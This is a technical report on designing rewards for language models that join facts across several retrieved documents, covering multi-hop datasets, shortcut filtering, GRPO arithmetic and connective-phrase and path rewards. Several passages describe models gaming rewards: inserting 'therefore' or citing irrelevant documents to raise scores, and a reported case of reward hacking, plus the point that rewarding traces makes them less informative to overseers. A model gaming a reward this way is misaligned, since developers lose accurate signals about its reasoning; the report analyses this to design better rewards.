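# Rewarding multi-hop reasoning links in language models that answer from several retrieved documents

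## How answers join facts from several documents, and what a reward can change

In retrieval-augmented answering, a language model answers questions using documents as well as its memory. A search component picks passages from a collection (Wikipedia, a company's files, medical papers), software places them in the model's prompt beside the question, and the model writes an answer. The model often writes out some working first, called its reasoning trace. One passage is enough to answer many questions. A multi-hop question requires joining two or more facts, which in this report come from different documents.

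Developers who want a model to join facts well can train it with a reward, a number that scores each response, so that high-scoring kinds of response become more likely. The hard part is choosing what to score. Connectives, such as "because", "therefore" and "which means", signal a relation between statements. They are easy to count and tend to appear where a writer has drawn a conclusion, but rewarding them may or may not lead the model to draw conclusions.

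### Supplied documents and searched-for documents

Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, built a large set of multi-hop questions over Wikipedia with two settings. In one, the model receives ten paragraphs: the two that the question's writer worked from, and eight distractors, which look relevant because a keyword search on the question found them but aren't needed to answer it. In the other, the model receives only the question and must find its evidence among the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles. Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt (2022), in *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation*, call these settings the closed and open domain. They distinguish the two by whether each question comes with its own set of documents that suffices to answer it, regardless of the size of the collection.

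Open search is difficult for multi-hop questions because the question may lack the words needed to find the next document. *Combining Lexical and Dense Retrieval for Computationally Efficient Multi-hop Question Answering* (2021) gives the example of a question about when the show that Skeet Ulrich stars in premiered, which never mentions the show's name, *Riverdale*. Some systems therefore read the results of the first search, reason about them, and search again with the new name. One search may still be enough for many questions. *Performance Prediction for Multi-hop Questions* (2023) estimated that about 20% of HotpotQA's training questions have a pure bridge path, where the search has to go through one document to reach the other, while 63% share enough terms with their supporting documents to count as mixed.

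When a model searches in turns, a reward designer can use its recorded queries as evidence of intermediate steps. For example, a query for *Riverdale*'s premiere date shows that the model had identified the show. If the model is instead given a fixed set of documents, the designer has only the text of its response.

### What counts as a link

A link is a step that draws a conclusion from facts in two documents which neither document supports alone. For documents A and B and a conclusion c, with ⊨ standing for "supports", three conditions must hold:

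A, B ⊨ c  and  A ⊭ c  and  B ⊭ c

The two negative conditions matter because a definition without them can be too broad. Mavi and colleagues' formal definition requires a set of more than one document that entails the answer. Read literally, this includes questions that a single document can answer, because if document A entails the answer by itself, so does A together with any other document. Barati, Ghafouri and Minaei-Bidgoli (2026), in *XHotpotQA*, exclude such questions by calling a question strictly multi-hop only if no smaller self-contained part of its evidence chain entails the answer. *FaithRL* (2026) does something similar by defining a question's evidence as the minimal set needed to answer it.

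Philosophers of argument were distinguishing linked from convergent support long before language models. David Hitchcock, in *The Linked-Convergent Distinction* (2014), discusses the argument that Mars has no life because its atmosphere is in a stable equilibrium, and would not be if there were life there. Neither premise supports the conclusion without the other, so their support is linked. Support is convergent when each reason would give the conclusion some support by itself. A response that cites two documents, each of which already states the answer, is well sourced, but its support is convergent. Hitchcock also allows that there may be no fact of the matter about whether a given argument is linked. This is hardly a problem for a question about someone's birthplace, but it could matter when the documents only make a conclusion more probable.

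The most common kind of multi-hop question requires joining two facts through a bridge entity, which is a person, place or thing that appears in both. For example, Yang and colleagues ask when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born, and the bridge entity is Thom Yorke. *MuSiQue* (2021) combines two simple questions into a multi-hop question when the answer to one is a named entity that the other mentions.

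Comparison questions name both entities, as in "Who has played for more NBA teams, Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant?", so the reader can look them up in either order. These questions need careful wording to require both articles. Yang and colleagues point out that "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?" can be answered from the article on Iron Maiden alone, whereas "Are Iron Maiden and AC/DC from the same country?" requires both.

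### The Harrow Bridge

Suppose a model receives the question "In which town was the designer of the Harrow Bridge born?" along with six documents.

- D1: Ilse Maren designed the Harrow Bridge.
- D2: Per Aslund designed the Harrow Tunnel.
- D3: irrelevant.
- D4: Ilse Maren was born in Tolvik.
- D5: Per Aslund was born in Grenna.
- D6: irrelevant.

D1 and D4 together support the conclusion that the designer came from Tolvik. This step is a link because D1 gives no birthplace and D4 doesn't mention the bridge. The bridge entity is Ilse Maren, not the bridge itself. All the names are invented, so the model cannot recall the answer from training. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) uses synthetic facts for the same reason, since apparent success with real facts may come from memorization.

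D2 and D5 form a rival chain with the same shape. *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested this layout on Llama2-7B, using template sentences filled with artificial names. One rival chain in the prompt halved the probability of the correct answer, and the model was close to guessing evenly between the two endpoints. After fine-tuning on 1,000 prompts with one rival chain each, it usually found the right endpoint even among five chains. Llama2-7B is old and small, and it had to answer immediately with no reasoning trace, so the failure rate is no guide to current systems. It is still useful to know that a model can find something of the right kind, such as a town or a family name, without following the chain to it, and that a small amount of training largely removed this error.

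Here are four responses the model might write.

| | Response | Connective? | Valid inference? | Right town? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | According to D1, Ilse Maren designed the Harrow Bridge. According to D4, she was born in Tolvik. The designer was born in Tolvik. | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | According to D1, Ilse Maren designed the Harrow Bridge. According to D4, she was born in Tolvik. Therefore, the designer was born in Tolvik. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
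| 3 | According to D1, Ilse Maren designed the Harrow Bridge. According to D5, Per Aslund was born in Grenna. Therefore, the designer was born in Grenna. | Yes | No | No |
| 4 | According to D4, Ilse Maren was born in Tolvik. Therefore, the designer was born in Tolvik. | Yes | No | Yes |

Response 4 is a guess. The model took the birthplace it found in D4, and because the documents contain two birthplaces, picking one at random would be right half the time. This is a shortcut, a way to reach the right answer without joining the facts. *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (2020) uses the term "disconnected reasoning" for cases where a model does not use one fact to select and use the other. The response gives no reason to connect Maren with the bridge, though a charitable reader might supply the missing premise from D1.

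Responses 1 and 2 contain the same inference, but only one of them has a connective. Leaving out the connective is normal in human writing too. *Let's be explicit about that* (2021) describes how annotators of a large discourse corpus mark relations between neighbouring sentences that are not joined by a connective, and then insert the one that fits best. Methods that look for connectives miss these unmarked steps. *Where Reasoning Breaks* (2026), which intervenes on a model's reasoning at logical connectives, lists them among its limitations.

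Responses 3 and 4 contain the connective without the inference. *Position* (2025), which is about models trained only to predict text, gives the prompt "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Sam made dinner. Therefore," and argues that such a model will continue with "Ann had lunch", which does not follow, by using the same internal circuits that complete valid arguments. Sometimes the prompt template includes the word. One template in *Evaluating Prompt Engineering Techniques for RAG in Small Language Models* (2026) puts "Therefore:" before the slot for the final answer, so a model that follows the template will produce the word however it reached the answer.

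Connectives can still be informative. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026), where models classified classroom talk, correct responses had 0.18 causal markers per 100 words and incorrect ones had 0.12. But these models were not being rewarded for writing "therefore", and the correlation may not hold for models that are.

### How a reward changes the model

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each according to probabilities. Reinforcement learning shifts those probabilities. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics, works like this:

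1. The model writes a group of responses to the same question. *DeepSeekMath* used 64.
2. A reward function or a reward model scores each response.
3. The training program turns each score into an advantage, a measure of how much better the response did than expected. "Expected" here means the group's average.
4. The program adjusts the model so that the tokens of responses with positive advantage become more likely, and those of responses with negative advantage less likely. A clipping rule and a penalty for drifting from a reference model keep the changes modest.

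Then the cycle repeats with other questions. In *DeepSeekMath* this raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 46.8% to 51.7% on the MATH benchmark.

The advantage of a response is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group standard deviation:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, while a process reward depends on the reasoning trace or on intermediate steps. Suppose the four Harrow Bridge responses form one group. The outcome reward is 1 for the answer "Tolvik", and the process reward is 1 for a valid link, as judged by a hypothetical checker that makes no mistakes.

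| Response | Outcome reward | Advantage | Process reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +0.58 | 1 | +1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | +0.58 | 1 | +1.00 |
| 3 | 0 | −1.73 | 0 | −1.00 |
| 4 | 1 | +0.58 | 0 | −1.00 |

For the outcome reward, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so a correct answer gets 0.25 / 0.433, or about 0.58. The guess in response 4 gets the same value as the two valid joins. Response 3, which has a reward of zero, gets about −1.73 because the rest of its group did better.

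Every token in a response shares that response's advantage, as *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) explains. *VeriGate* (2026) identifies this as a weakness of outcome-only GRPO, since good and bad steps get the same credit. In the example, three responses open with D1, and their outcome advantages sum to −0.58. One opens with D4, with an advantage of +0.58. Ignoring GRPO's length adjustment, this group therefore nudges the model towards opening with D4, which is the guess. With the process reward, the sums are +1 for D1 and −1 for D4, so the group nudges the model towards D1 instead. Over many groups the outcome reward should do better than this, because guesses will often land on Grenna. But it separates joining from guessing only when guesses fail in this way, so it provides very little signal for telling them apart where a shortcut nearly always works.

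A process reward can also score each step. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version in which the program normalizes the step rewards across the whole group and gives each token the sum of the normalized rewards from its own step onwards. If the group contains only responses 2 and 3, and each sentence scores 1 for stating a needed fact or drawing a valid conclusion and 0 otherwise, response 2 scores 1, 1, 1 and response 3 scores 1, 0, 0. Each 1 normalizes to +0.71 and each 0 to −1.41. Both responses open with the same true sentence, but its tokens get +2.12 in response 2 and −2.12 in response 3, because each total includes the later steps. These two effects roughly cancel, so the net change falls where the responses diverge, at the choice between D4 and D5, which is about where one would want it.

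Implementations differ in how they scale the advantages. The figures above are divided by the population standard deviation, as in *Balanced Aggregation*. *Residual Advantage* (2026) uses the sample standard deviation, which would make the outcome advantages +0.50 and −1.50. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) skips the division, which would leave +0.25 and −0.75. These choices don't change the ranking within a group. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared four variants of the calculation on school mathematics with a 1-billion-parameter model. Average accuracy ranged from 49.7% to 53.7%, but two runs of the same variant differed by up to 1.8 points, so a test this short and small gives little reason to prefer any variant.

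The group matters more than the denominator, because GRPO can only compare responses that the model wrote. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) notes that when the samples are alike, the advantages vanish and learning stalls. If all four responses end in "Tolvik", two by joining D1 to D4 and two by guessing, an outcome reward gives each an advantage of zero. A process reward could still distinguish the joined answers from the guesses. If all four are guesses, a process reward cannot distinguish them either, and the model learns nothing about joining from that group.

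## Choosing questions that need more than one document

If D5 is missing from the Harrow Bridge documents, Tolvik is the only birthplace they mention. A model that looks for any sentence containing "born in" will then answer correctly every time, without finding out who designed the bridge.

*MuSiQue* includes a calculation of how this changes the incentives. Let p be the probability that a model gets each step right when it has the previous answer, and r the probability that it gets the last step right without the previous answer. If the steps are independent, the model gets all k right with probability pᵏ. Suppose p is 0.9. Without D5, finding "the birthplace" is as easy as finding Maren's birthplace, so r is also 0.9, but joining the two facts succeeds only 0.9² = 81% of the time. The outcome reward therefore favours guessing. With D5, r falls to 0.45 and joining is better. Longer chains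 need more protection against guessing, because joining four facts succeeds only 66% of the time and r doesn't fall with the number of steps.

Adding a reward for links does not fix this, because the model could pick out Tolvik first and then write a sentence about D1 to match. The trace would contain a valid link and the answer would be correct, but the answer would not have depended on the link. This is why the choice of questions comes before the design of the reward.

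### Ways around the join

A question meant to need several documents can sometimes be answered from one. It may contain a condition that the reader can ignore, or another document may state the whole conclusion. Mavi and colleagues give the example of a question asking who was US president in the year World War II began. Its writer may have had in mind one document for the year and another for the president, but a third could contain both facts.

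A model can also identify the answer from its type alone, as in the Harrow Bridge example without D5. This depends on the other documents in the prompt, so the same question can require a join with one set of distractors but not with another.

Finally, the model may already know the answer. Most multi-hop datasets use Wikipedia, which language models are also commonly trained on. Distractors don't help in that case, because the model can answer without the documents.

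### What went wrong with HotpotQA

Yang and colleagues built HotpotQA by showing crowd workers the opening paragraphs of two Wikipedia articles, usually ones where the first linked to the second, and asking for a question that required both. They collected 112,779 valid examples. They separated out 18,089 training questions from workers whose questions mostly needed only one paragraph, but kept these in the default training set. They checked samples of the rest by hand and classed over 90% as multi-hop.

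Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, tested this with a model that could not combine information from different paragraphs. The model used BERT, a small language model from 2018, to read each of the ten paragraphs separately, then took its answer from the paragraph that seemed most likely to contain one. It scored 67.08 F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer that runs from 0 to 100. The best system they listed scored 69.76, though on a different set of test questions.

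People could do it too. On 200 bridge questions, graduate students scored 87.37 F1 with all ten paragraphs and 82.06 when one of the two needed paragraphs was missing. Min and colleagues then sorted 100 bridge questions by what made this possible:

- 27% did require a join.
- 35% had weak distractors. One question asks for the former name of the animal that a nature reserve protects, and only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal.
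- 26% contained redundant conditions, such as a description of a company's founder when the company had only one founder.
- 8% were ordinary single-fact questions.
- The other 4% had wrong or ambiguous answers.

The gap between 27% and over 90% arises mostly because the two groups judged different things. Yang and colleagues looked at the reasoning a question seems to call for, while Min and colleagues also considered the paragraphs supplied with it. A reward depends on what the question requires given those paragraphs, because a model in training will use whatever is in the prompt.

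Better distractors may block a shortcut only until the model trains on them. Min and colleagues chose new distractors that were most likely to mislead their single-paragraph model, and its score fell to 46.84. When they retrained the model on questions with such distractors, its score recovered to 60.10. This matters a great deal for reinforcement learning, where the model practises on the chosen distractors for the whole run and may learn a shortcut it couldn't use at the start.

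### Building questions from connected parts

Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) replaced the crowd workers with templates in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*. Their dataset, 2WikiMultihopQA, has 192,606 questions built from Wikidata, a database that stores facts as triples such as (*La La Land*, distributor, Summit Entertainment). For a bridge question, the first article had to mention the bridge entity but not the answer, and the second had to mention the answer. They also chose distractors of the same entity types as the needed articles.

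A single-hop model scored 8.7 F1 points lower on 2WikiMultiHopQA than on HotpotQA, which Ho and colleagues took as evidence that many of its questions require combining information from more than one document. However, they also used a single-hop model to split the data, and put every question it solved into the training set. These make up 154,878 of the 167,454 training questions, or 92%. The development and test questions are harder, but a reward would be applied to the training questions.

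MuSiQue starts from single-hop questions and checks each connection before using it. For example, "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" combines a question about who the first president was (Sam Nujoma) with a question about who succeeded Sam Nujoma. The filter works on the two parts separately:

1. Models try to answer the first question with no documents. If their answers overlap too much with the correct one (an average F1 of 0.5 or more), the question fails.
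2. Models try to answer the second question with the bridge entity blanked out, as in "Who succeeded ____?", given the right paragraph and nine distractors. If they can still find the answer, the question fails. The rule is slightly more lenient when they get the answer but can't identify the right paragraph.

The models had trained on other questions of the same kind, so they had a chance to learn the shortcuts. Only 26.5% of the second questions remained.

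The surviving pairs became chains of two to four steps, which crowd workers turned into natural questions. Each question comes with 20 paragraphs. The distractors among them are paragraphs needed to answer other single-hop questions, so a model can't spot the right ones by their general appearance. The finished dataset has 24,814 answerable questions, 19,938 of them for training, and the crowd work cost about $11,000.

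*MuSiQue* compares the three datasets using training sets of 20,000 questions each. The scores are F1 for the answer.

| Model | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees one selected paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Sees the paragraphs but not the question | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |
| Sees the question but no paragraphs | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |

The 50.1 is remarkable for a model that was not given the question. It also identified the needed paragraphs in 2WikiMultihopQA with 92.0 F1, so they must have been easy to tell apart from the distractors.

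Both the filter and the way of splitting the data lowered the single-paragraph score on MuSiQue, which was 32.0 with both in place. Without the filter, the score was 59.2. With a random split, in which training and test questions could share sub-questions, answers or paragraphs, it was 85.1. The final score is still well above zero, so some questions still have shortcuts.

MuSiQue also has a version in which every question appears twice, once with sufficient paragraphs and once with paragraphs that all lack the answer to one sub-question. A model must recognize which copy has sufficient paragraphs to get credit for the pair. The single-paragraph model scored 2.3 on this version's test set, compared with 35.7 on the ordinary one. Training on both copies would reduce the reward for guessing, because a model that guesses will tend to answer the insufficient copy too.

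MuSiQue is still useful in 2026, partly because it includes the sub-questions and their answers. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) has a model answer the sub-questions in order, inserting each answer into the next one. But the models used to filter MuSiQue's questions date from around 2020. A current model knows much more of Wikipedia, so it might not need documents to answer some of the questions that passed the filter.

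### Edited and fictional documents

A developer can change facts in the documents so that a model gets no reward for answering from memory. In the Namibia example, the developer could give Nujoma's successor an invented name in every document and change the correct answer to match. The developer would have to change every mention consistently, though, and the model would be practising on false statements about real people. Renaming everyone avoids the second problem.

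Neither kind of edit stops the model from guessing the answer by its type, so fictional documents need rival chains as well. A program that writes the documents can easily add these chains. Guo and colleagues' result with Llama2-7B suggests that training on such documents is worthwhile.

*Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to questions from rule-generated fictional worlds, including family relations and logic puzzles. F1 improved on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA, MuSiQue and two other benchmarks, which is surprising given how simple the training text is. Since the models had probably seen Wikipedia before, they might only have become better at combining facts they remembered. The paper raises this possibility but concludes that the skill extends to unfamiliar knowledge.

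### Scoring questions by what the full evidence adds

Developers can also have a language model write the questions. *BRIEF* (2024) warns that such questions may look complex without needing several sources, and uses rules about bridge entities to remove some of them. A system called Dr. Zero trains one model to write questions and another to answer them by searching, and rewards the first for questions that are difficult for the second. When Qian, Liang and colleagues (2026) reproduced it with a 3-billion-parameter model in *Dr. Free*, they found that the answers to 96.4% of the questions labelled multi-hop were already in the passage that the question-writing model started from. One question labelled three-hop was "What is the fundamental group of a topological group G?"

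Their own system, Dr. Free, gives the writer a chain of entities from Wikidata along with a Wikipedia passage for each. It then scores the question by how much the complete set of passages helps a fixed model predict the answer, compared with the best available shortcut. For a question q, an answer A of |A| tokens and a context c, the score is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens:

ℓ(A | q, c) = (1/|A|) Σₜ log π(aₜ | q, c, a₁ … aₜ₋₁)

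The gain is the margin over the strongest shortcut:

g = ℓ(A | q, full evidence) − max over b in B of ℓ(A | q, b)

The set B contains an empty context, the starting passage, the results of a single search, and each passage in the chain by itself. Negative gains count as zero, and a smooth cap limits the reward:

reward = 3 × tanh(max(0, g) / 3)

The writer gets this reward only if its output has the right format, its answer matches the end of the chain, and the answer appears in a passage other than the starting one. The writer also gets a small separate reward for format.

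Here is how the calculation might go for two questions about the Harrow Bridge. The log-probabilities are invented, and I treat "Tolvik" as one token.

| Context | "In which town was the designer of the Harrow Bridge born?" | "In which town was Ilse Maren, designer of the Harrow Bridge, born?" |
|---|---|---|
| D1 and D4 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Nothing | −7.00 | −7.00 |
| D1 alone | −6.00 | −6.00 |
| One search | −5.50 | −0.05 |
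| D4 alone | −0.45 | −0.05 |
| Gain | 0.40 | 0 |

The second question names the bridge entity, so D4 is enough and the gain is zero. The first question gets only a small reward, since D4 mentions just one town and a model that sees D4 will probably guess Tolvik. If D5 were added to every context, the guess would have a 50% chance of being right, a log-probability of ln 0.5, or −0.69, and the gain would rise to 0.64. With five equally plausible towns, the gain would be about 1.56. Dr. Free tests each passage without added distractors, but a developer who uses the margin as a filter could include them.

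The gain depends heavily on which shortcuts B includes. For one question in the paper, adding individual passages to the comparison lowered the gain from 9.754, which would have earned almost the maximum reward, to −0.117. B still misses some shortcuts in longer chains because it doesn't include pairs of passages. A three-hop question that two passages can answer could get a positive gain, unless a single search returns both.

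Qian and colleagues evaluated the answering model on seven question-answering benchmarks, four of them multi-hop. With the 3-billion-parameter model, Dr. Free averaged 37.5% exact matches, against 32.6% reported for Dr. Zero. On MuSiQue, it scored 17.2% against 9.1%. A fairer test of the reward is to keep the Wikidata chains and replace the margin with the difficulty reward. This lowered Dr. Free's average to 34.3%. Three repeats of the full method had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so the 3.2-point drop is probably not noise.

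Removing the starting-passage comparison from B lowered the average to 31.6%, which is worse than with the difficulty reward. Perhaps the writer shifts towards whichever shortcut B leaves out.

They also had GPT-4o try to answer 100 questions from each method using only the shortcut contexts. A single passage was enough for 88% of Dr. Zero's questions, 51% of those from Wikidata chains with the difficulty reward, and 5% of Dr. Free's. This is encouraging, but the audit covers the same shortcuts that the reward penalizes, so it can't show whether others remain. The margin trains only the model that writes questions, while the answering model received an ordinary outcome reward, so the results don't directly test rewarding written links.

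### Which questions to use

| Source | Cost | Realism | Resistance to shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Free, about 90,000 training questions | People wrote the questions from real articles | Weak, especially against guessing by type |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | Free, about 167,000 training questions | Real articles, template questions | Weak in the training set |
| MuSiQue | Free, about 20,000 training questions | Real paragraphs, some contrived questions | Better, but memory needs a new check |
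| Edited real documents | Moderate, since edits must be consistent | Real prose with false facts or names | Good against memory, no help against guessing by type |
| Rule-generated fiction | Low | Simple, repetitive text | Good against memory, and against guessing if there are enough rivals |
| Wikidata chains with the margin | Computing time | Real passages, sometimes awkward questions | Good against the shortcuts in B |

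The questions can be very awkwardly worded. One example from Qian and colleagues is "Which family of the payload specialist that flew on STS-41-D?" Their method takes fairly little compute, though. On eight H800 processors, 50 updates of the question writer took 0.82 hours, compared with 7.88 for Dr. Zero, and building the reusable pool of chains took less than an hour. Kansal and Jha also used a knowledge graph in the training study that the next section describes.

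For most developers, MuSiQue is a sensible place to start, with rule-generated fiction added so that the model can't rely on memory. Generating questions from a knowledge graph makes more sense when 20,000 questions are too few, or when the documents come from a specialist field that the public datasets don't cover.

### A filtering procedure

The following procedure works for questions from any of these sources. The thresholds are suggestions, and the comparison with missing documents is a simple test related to the disconnected-reasoning probe covered later.

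1. For each question, record the answer, its alternative spellings, the bridge entity and the needed documents. Discard the question if it names the bridge entity or if any one document states the whole conclusion.
2. Add distractors until the prompt contains at least five plausible answers of the right type. Give each rival a chain of its own, as D2 and D5 do for Per Aslund.
3. Ask a strong model to answer with all the documents. If it can't, check the question by hand, since the recorded answer may be wrong or ambiguous.
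4. Take the model that will be trained and sample 16 answers with no documents, 16 with each needed document alone, and 16 with each needed document missing but the distractors still there. Shuffle the documents each time. Otherwise, a model that always picks the first town will pass or fail according to where the right town happens to be.
5. Discard the question if the model gets more than 6 of 16 right in any of these conditions. A model guessing evenly among five towns would exceed this about 3% of the time, so the rule loses few good questions. In the single-document condition there may be only one town to choose from, so add the rivals' final documents there too.
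6. Fine-tune a small copy of the model on prompts with a needed document missing, and test it on questions it hasn't seen. If it does much better than chance, the set contains a shortcut that training can teach. Look at what it gets right, change the distractors and go back to step 4.
7. Split the questions so that training and test sets share no sub-questions, answers or needed documents. Check this even in a published dataset: *Compositional Self-Improvement* excluded 22 MuSiQue training questions that matched a development question or sub-question.
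8. Read 100 of the surviving questions with their documents, and try to answer each one without making the join.
9. Repeat steps 4 and 5 on a sample of questions during training, using the latest version of the model, and replace any that it has learned to answer from incomplete documents.

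## Rewarding connective phrases directly

Once the questions require combining facts from different documents, the simplest way to encourage a model to write out the links between them is to reward the words that tend to accompany those links. A short program can look for "therefore" in a response without an answer key or a second model. But in the Harrow Bridge responses, "therefore" appears in one valid inference and two invalid ones. A careful rule can exclude some of the invalid inferences. The experiments described below used medical multiple-choice questions, mathematics and open-ended requests, and none of them gave the model retrieved documents.

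### How to write a phrase reward

The designer starts with a list of phrases, such as "therefore", "thus", "because" and "which means". The simplest reward is 1 if any of them appears and 0 otherwise. A count gives more for more phrases, up to a cap:

reward = min(1, r × n)

Here n is the number of connectives found and r is the reward for each. If r is 0.25, a response gets full marks for four connectives. A two-hop question needs only one link, so this reward encourages the model to add three connectives that don't link anything. Capping the count at the number of links the question needs would be better.

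If the program counts each phrase only once, repeating "therefore" doesn't raise the reward, but using more of the listed phrases still does. A repetition penalty, which lowers the reward when long word sequences recur, discourages the model from copying whole sentences. The program can also miscount connectives, because "thus" appears inside "enthusiasm" and "since" often refers to time. Retrieved documents also contain connectives, so the program should ignore sentences the model copied from them.

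A stricter rule gives the reward only when the connective stands between statements that cite different documents. Taken literally, this rule would reward a model for writing "According to D1, Ilse Maren designed the Harrow Bridge. Therefore, according to D4, she was born in Tolvik." Both statements are true, but the second doesn't follow from the first. The literal rule also gives no reward to Response 2, which follows the natural order of putting both premises before "Therefore".

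The designer wants a connective whose premises cite two documents. For "therefore" and "which means", the program can look for two citations in the sentences just before the connective. For "because", the program has to look after the connective, since the conclusion usually comes first. In a longer chain, a link may join one new document to the previous conclusion, so the program should count that conclusion as a source.

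Here are the scores of the four Harrow Bridge responses under each rule. A repetition penalty would not change them, because none of the responses repeats a long sequence.

| Response | Any phrase | Count, 0.25 each | Connective between two citations | Premises cite two documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: valid join, no connective | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2: valid join with "Therefore" | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
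| 3: wrong person's birthplace | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| 4: guess from D4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The yes/no test and the count lead to the same advantages because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Responses 2, 3 and 4 each get +0.58, and response 1 gets −1.73. Training therefore discourages response 1, a valid join without a connective, as strongly as the outcome reward discouraged the wrong answer. The literal rule gives every response zero, so the model learns nothing from the group.

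The rule about premises is the best of these. It gives +1 to responses 2 and 3 and −1 to responses 1 and 4, so it at least penalizes the guess. But it doesn't distinguish Tolvik from Grenna, and the model could earn +1 for a guess by citing an irrelevant document first, since "According to D3" followed by anything would satisfy the rule.

Adding a phrase reward to the answer reward with a very small weight is only partly safe. If every response in a group is correct, the answer reward is the same for all of them and only the phrase reward differs. Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards then scales that difference up to full size, however small the weight. A later section covers weighting and gating.

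### The reasoning trace or the visible answer

A reward on the reasoning trace acts on the text where the model works out its answer, so it may change the reasoning. It also trains the model to make its reasoning look a certain way. Developers often read traces to find out why a model gave an answer, and traces become less informative when the model has been rewarded for making them sound logical. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought, another name for the reasoning trace.

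Connectives are more useful to readers in the visible answer than in the trace, because readers need to see how D1 and D4 fit together and may never see the trace. However, the model may have already chosen its answer before writing the visible text, and could add the connective afterwards. Scoring only the visible answer can still affect the trace, because GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. If responses with connectives in the answer also tend to have them in the trace, training will make both more common.

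For retrieval, the visible answer seems the better place to start, because the citations have to be there anyway and developers can still compare it with an unscored trace.

### Connectives in a medical training reward

Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, included connectives in one of the rewards they tried for medical multiple-choice questions. They generated the questions from paths through a medical knowledge graph, which stores facts as triples, as Wikidata does. Each question therefore came with the chain of facts needed to answer it, which the model had to supply from memory.

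They trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters in two stages, first with supervised fine-tuning on worked answers to 19,660 questions, then with GRPO on another 5,000 questions. The training questions had one to three hops, and the 3,675 test questions had two to five.

Kansal and Jha tried four kinds of reward:

- The binary reward gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A "negative" version gives 0.1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.
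- The path reward measures how many entities from the chain of facts appear in the trace.
- The similarity reward measures word overlap with a trace written by a larger model.
- The "thinking quality" reward gives 50% of its weight to a trace longer than 20 characters, 30% to words such as "first", "then", "therefore" and "finally", and 20% to numbered lists. A penalty reduces it for repetitive text.

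Even an answer as short as "Tolvik, I would guess" passes the length test, so nearly every response will get that half of the reward, and it cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group mean. Of the half that can vary, 60% depends on the keywords and 40% on the numbered lists, so apart from the repetition penalty, this was mostly a reward for using keywords.

Kansal and Jha say that the thinking-quality reward made outputs more readable at first, but was often unstable and led to reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing what the designer meant it to encourage. They report no separate accuracy figure for it. The closest evidence is their comparison of reward combinations on the 8-billion-parameter model:

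| Reward used after supervised fine-tuning | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 70.86% |
| Binary | 79.46% |
| Negative binary | 79.54% |
| Path | 79.29% |
| Path and binary | 68.03% |
| Path and negative binary | 82.20% |
| Path, binary, similarity and thinking quality | 55.21% |

Accuracy falls sharply in the last row, but the results don't establish that the keywords caused it. Path and binary rewards together had already brought accuracy below the supervised baseline without any keywords. Accuracy dropped a further 12.8 points when similarity and thinking quality were both added, and no run adds only one of them.

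The combined reward also did not collapse when Kansal and Jha skipped the supervised stage. With 10,000 examples it reached 68.44%, higher than the untrained model (64.98%) and the binary reward (67.56%). They did not run it with 5,000 examples, so the comparison with 55.21% isn't exact. The 68.44% figure appears again for 24,660 examples, and 68.03% appears again for the similarity reward without fine-tuning. These repeats could be coincidences or copying errors, so the numbers warrant some caution.

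Replacing the binary reward with the negative one improved the path combination by 14 points, which is also strange. GRPO subtracts the group mean, so only the gap between the rewards for a right and a wrong answer matters, and that gap is 1 for the binary reward and 1.1 for the negative one. The two rewards should have almost the same effect by themselves, and they did. They should also have very similar effects when combined with the path reward, because 1 and 1.1 are nearly the same weight.

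Kansal and Jha say the ordinary version can be unstable when combined with the path reward, and that the negative version fixes this. Unless their program departs from the standard formula, large random variation between runs seems a more likely explanation, in which case one run at 55.21% isn't strong evidence. They sampled only two responses per question, which makes training noisy. With two responses, any difference in reward, however small, produces advantages of the same size, so one extra "therefore" could matter as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

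### What path coverage measures

The path reward is worth a closer look, because it did best in combination and developers could adapt it to documents. Let T(r) be the set of tokens in the reasoning trace r, and T(P) the tokens naming the entities on the path P. Coverage is the share of path tokens that appear in the trace:

coverage = |T(r) ∩ T(P)| / |T(P)|

path reward = min(1.2 × coverage + 0.3 × b, 1.5)

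The bonus b is 1 if at least two path entities appear and 0 otherwise. A further factor lowers the reward for repetitive text.

The path for the Harrow Bridge question runs from the Harrow Bridge to Ilse Maren to Tolvik. If each name counts as one token, responses 1 and 2 mention all three and get 1.5. Response 3 omits Tolvik and response 4 omits the bridge, so each gets 1.2 × 2/3 + 0.3 = 1.1. Unlike the phrase rewards, this reward scores both valid joins above both failures, regardless of the connective.

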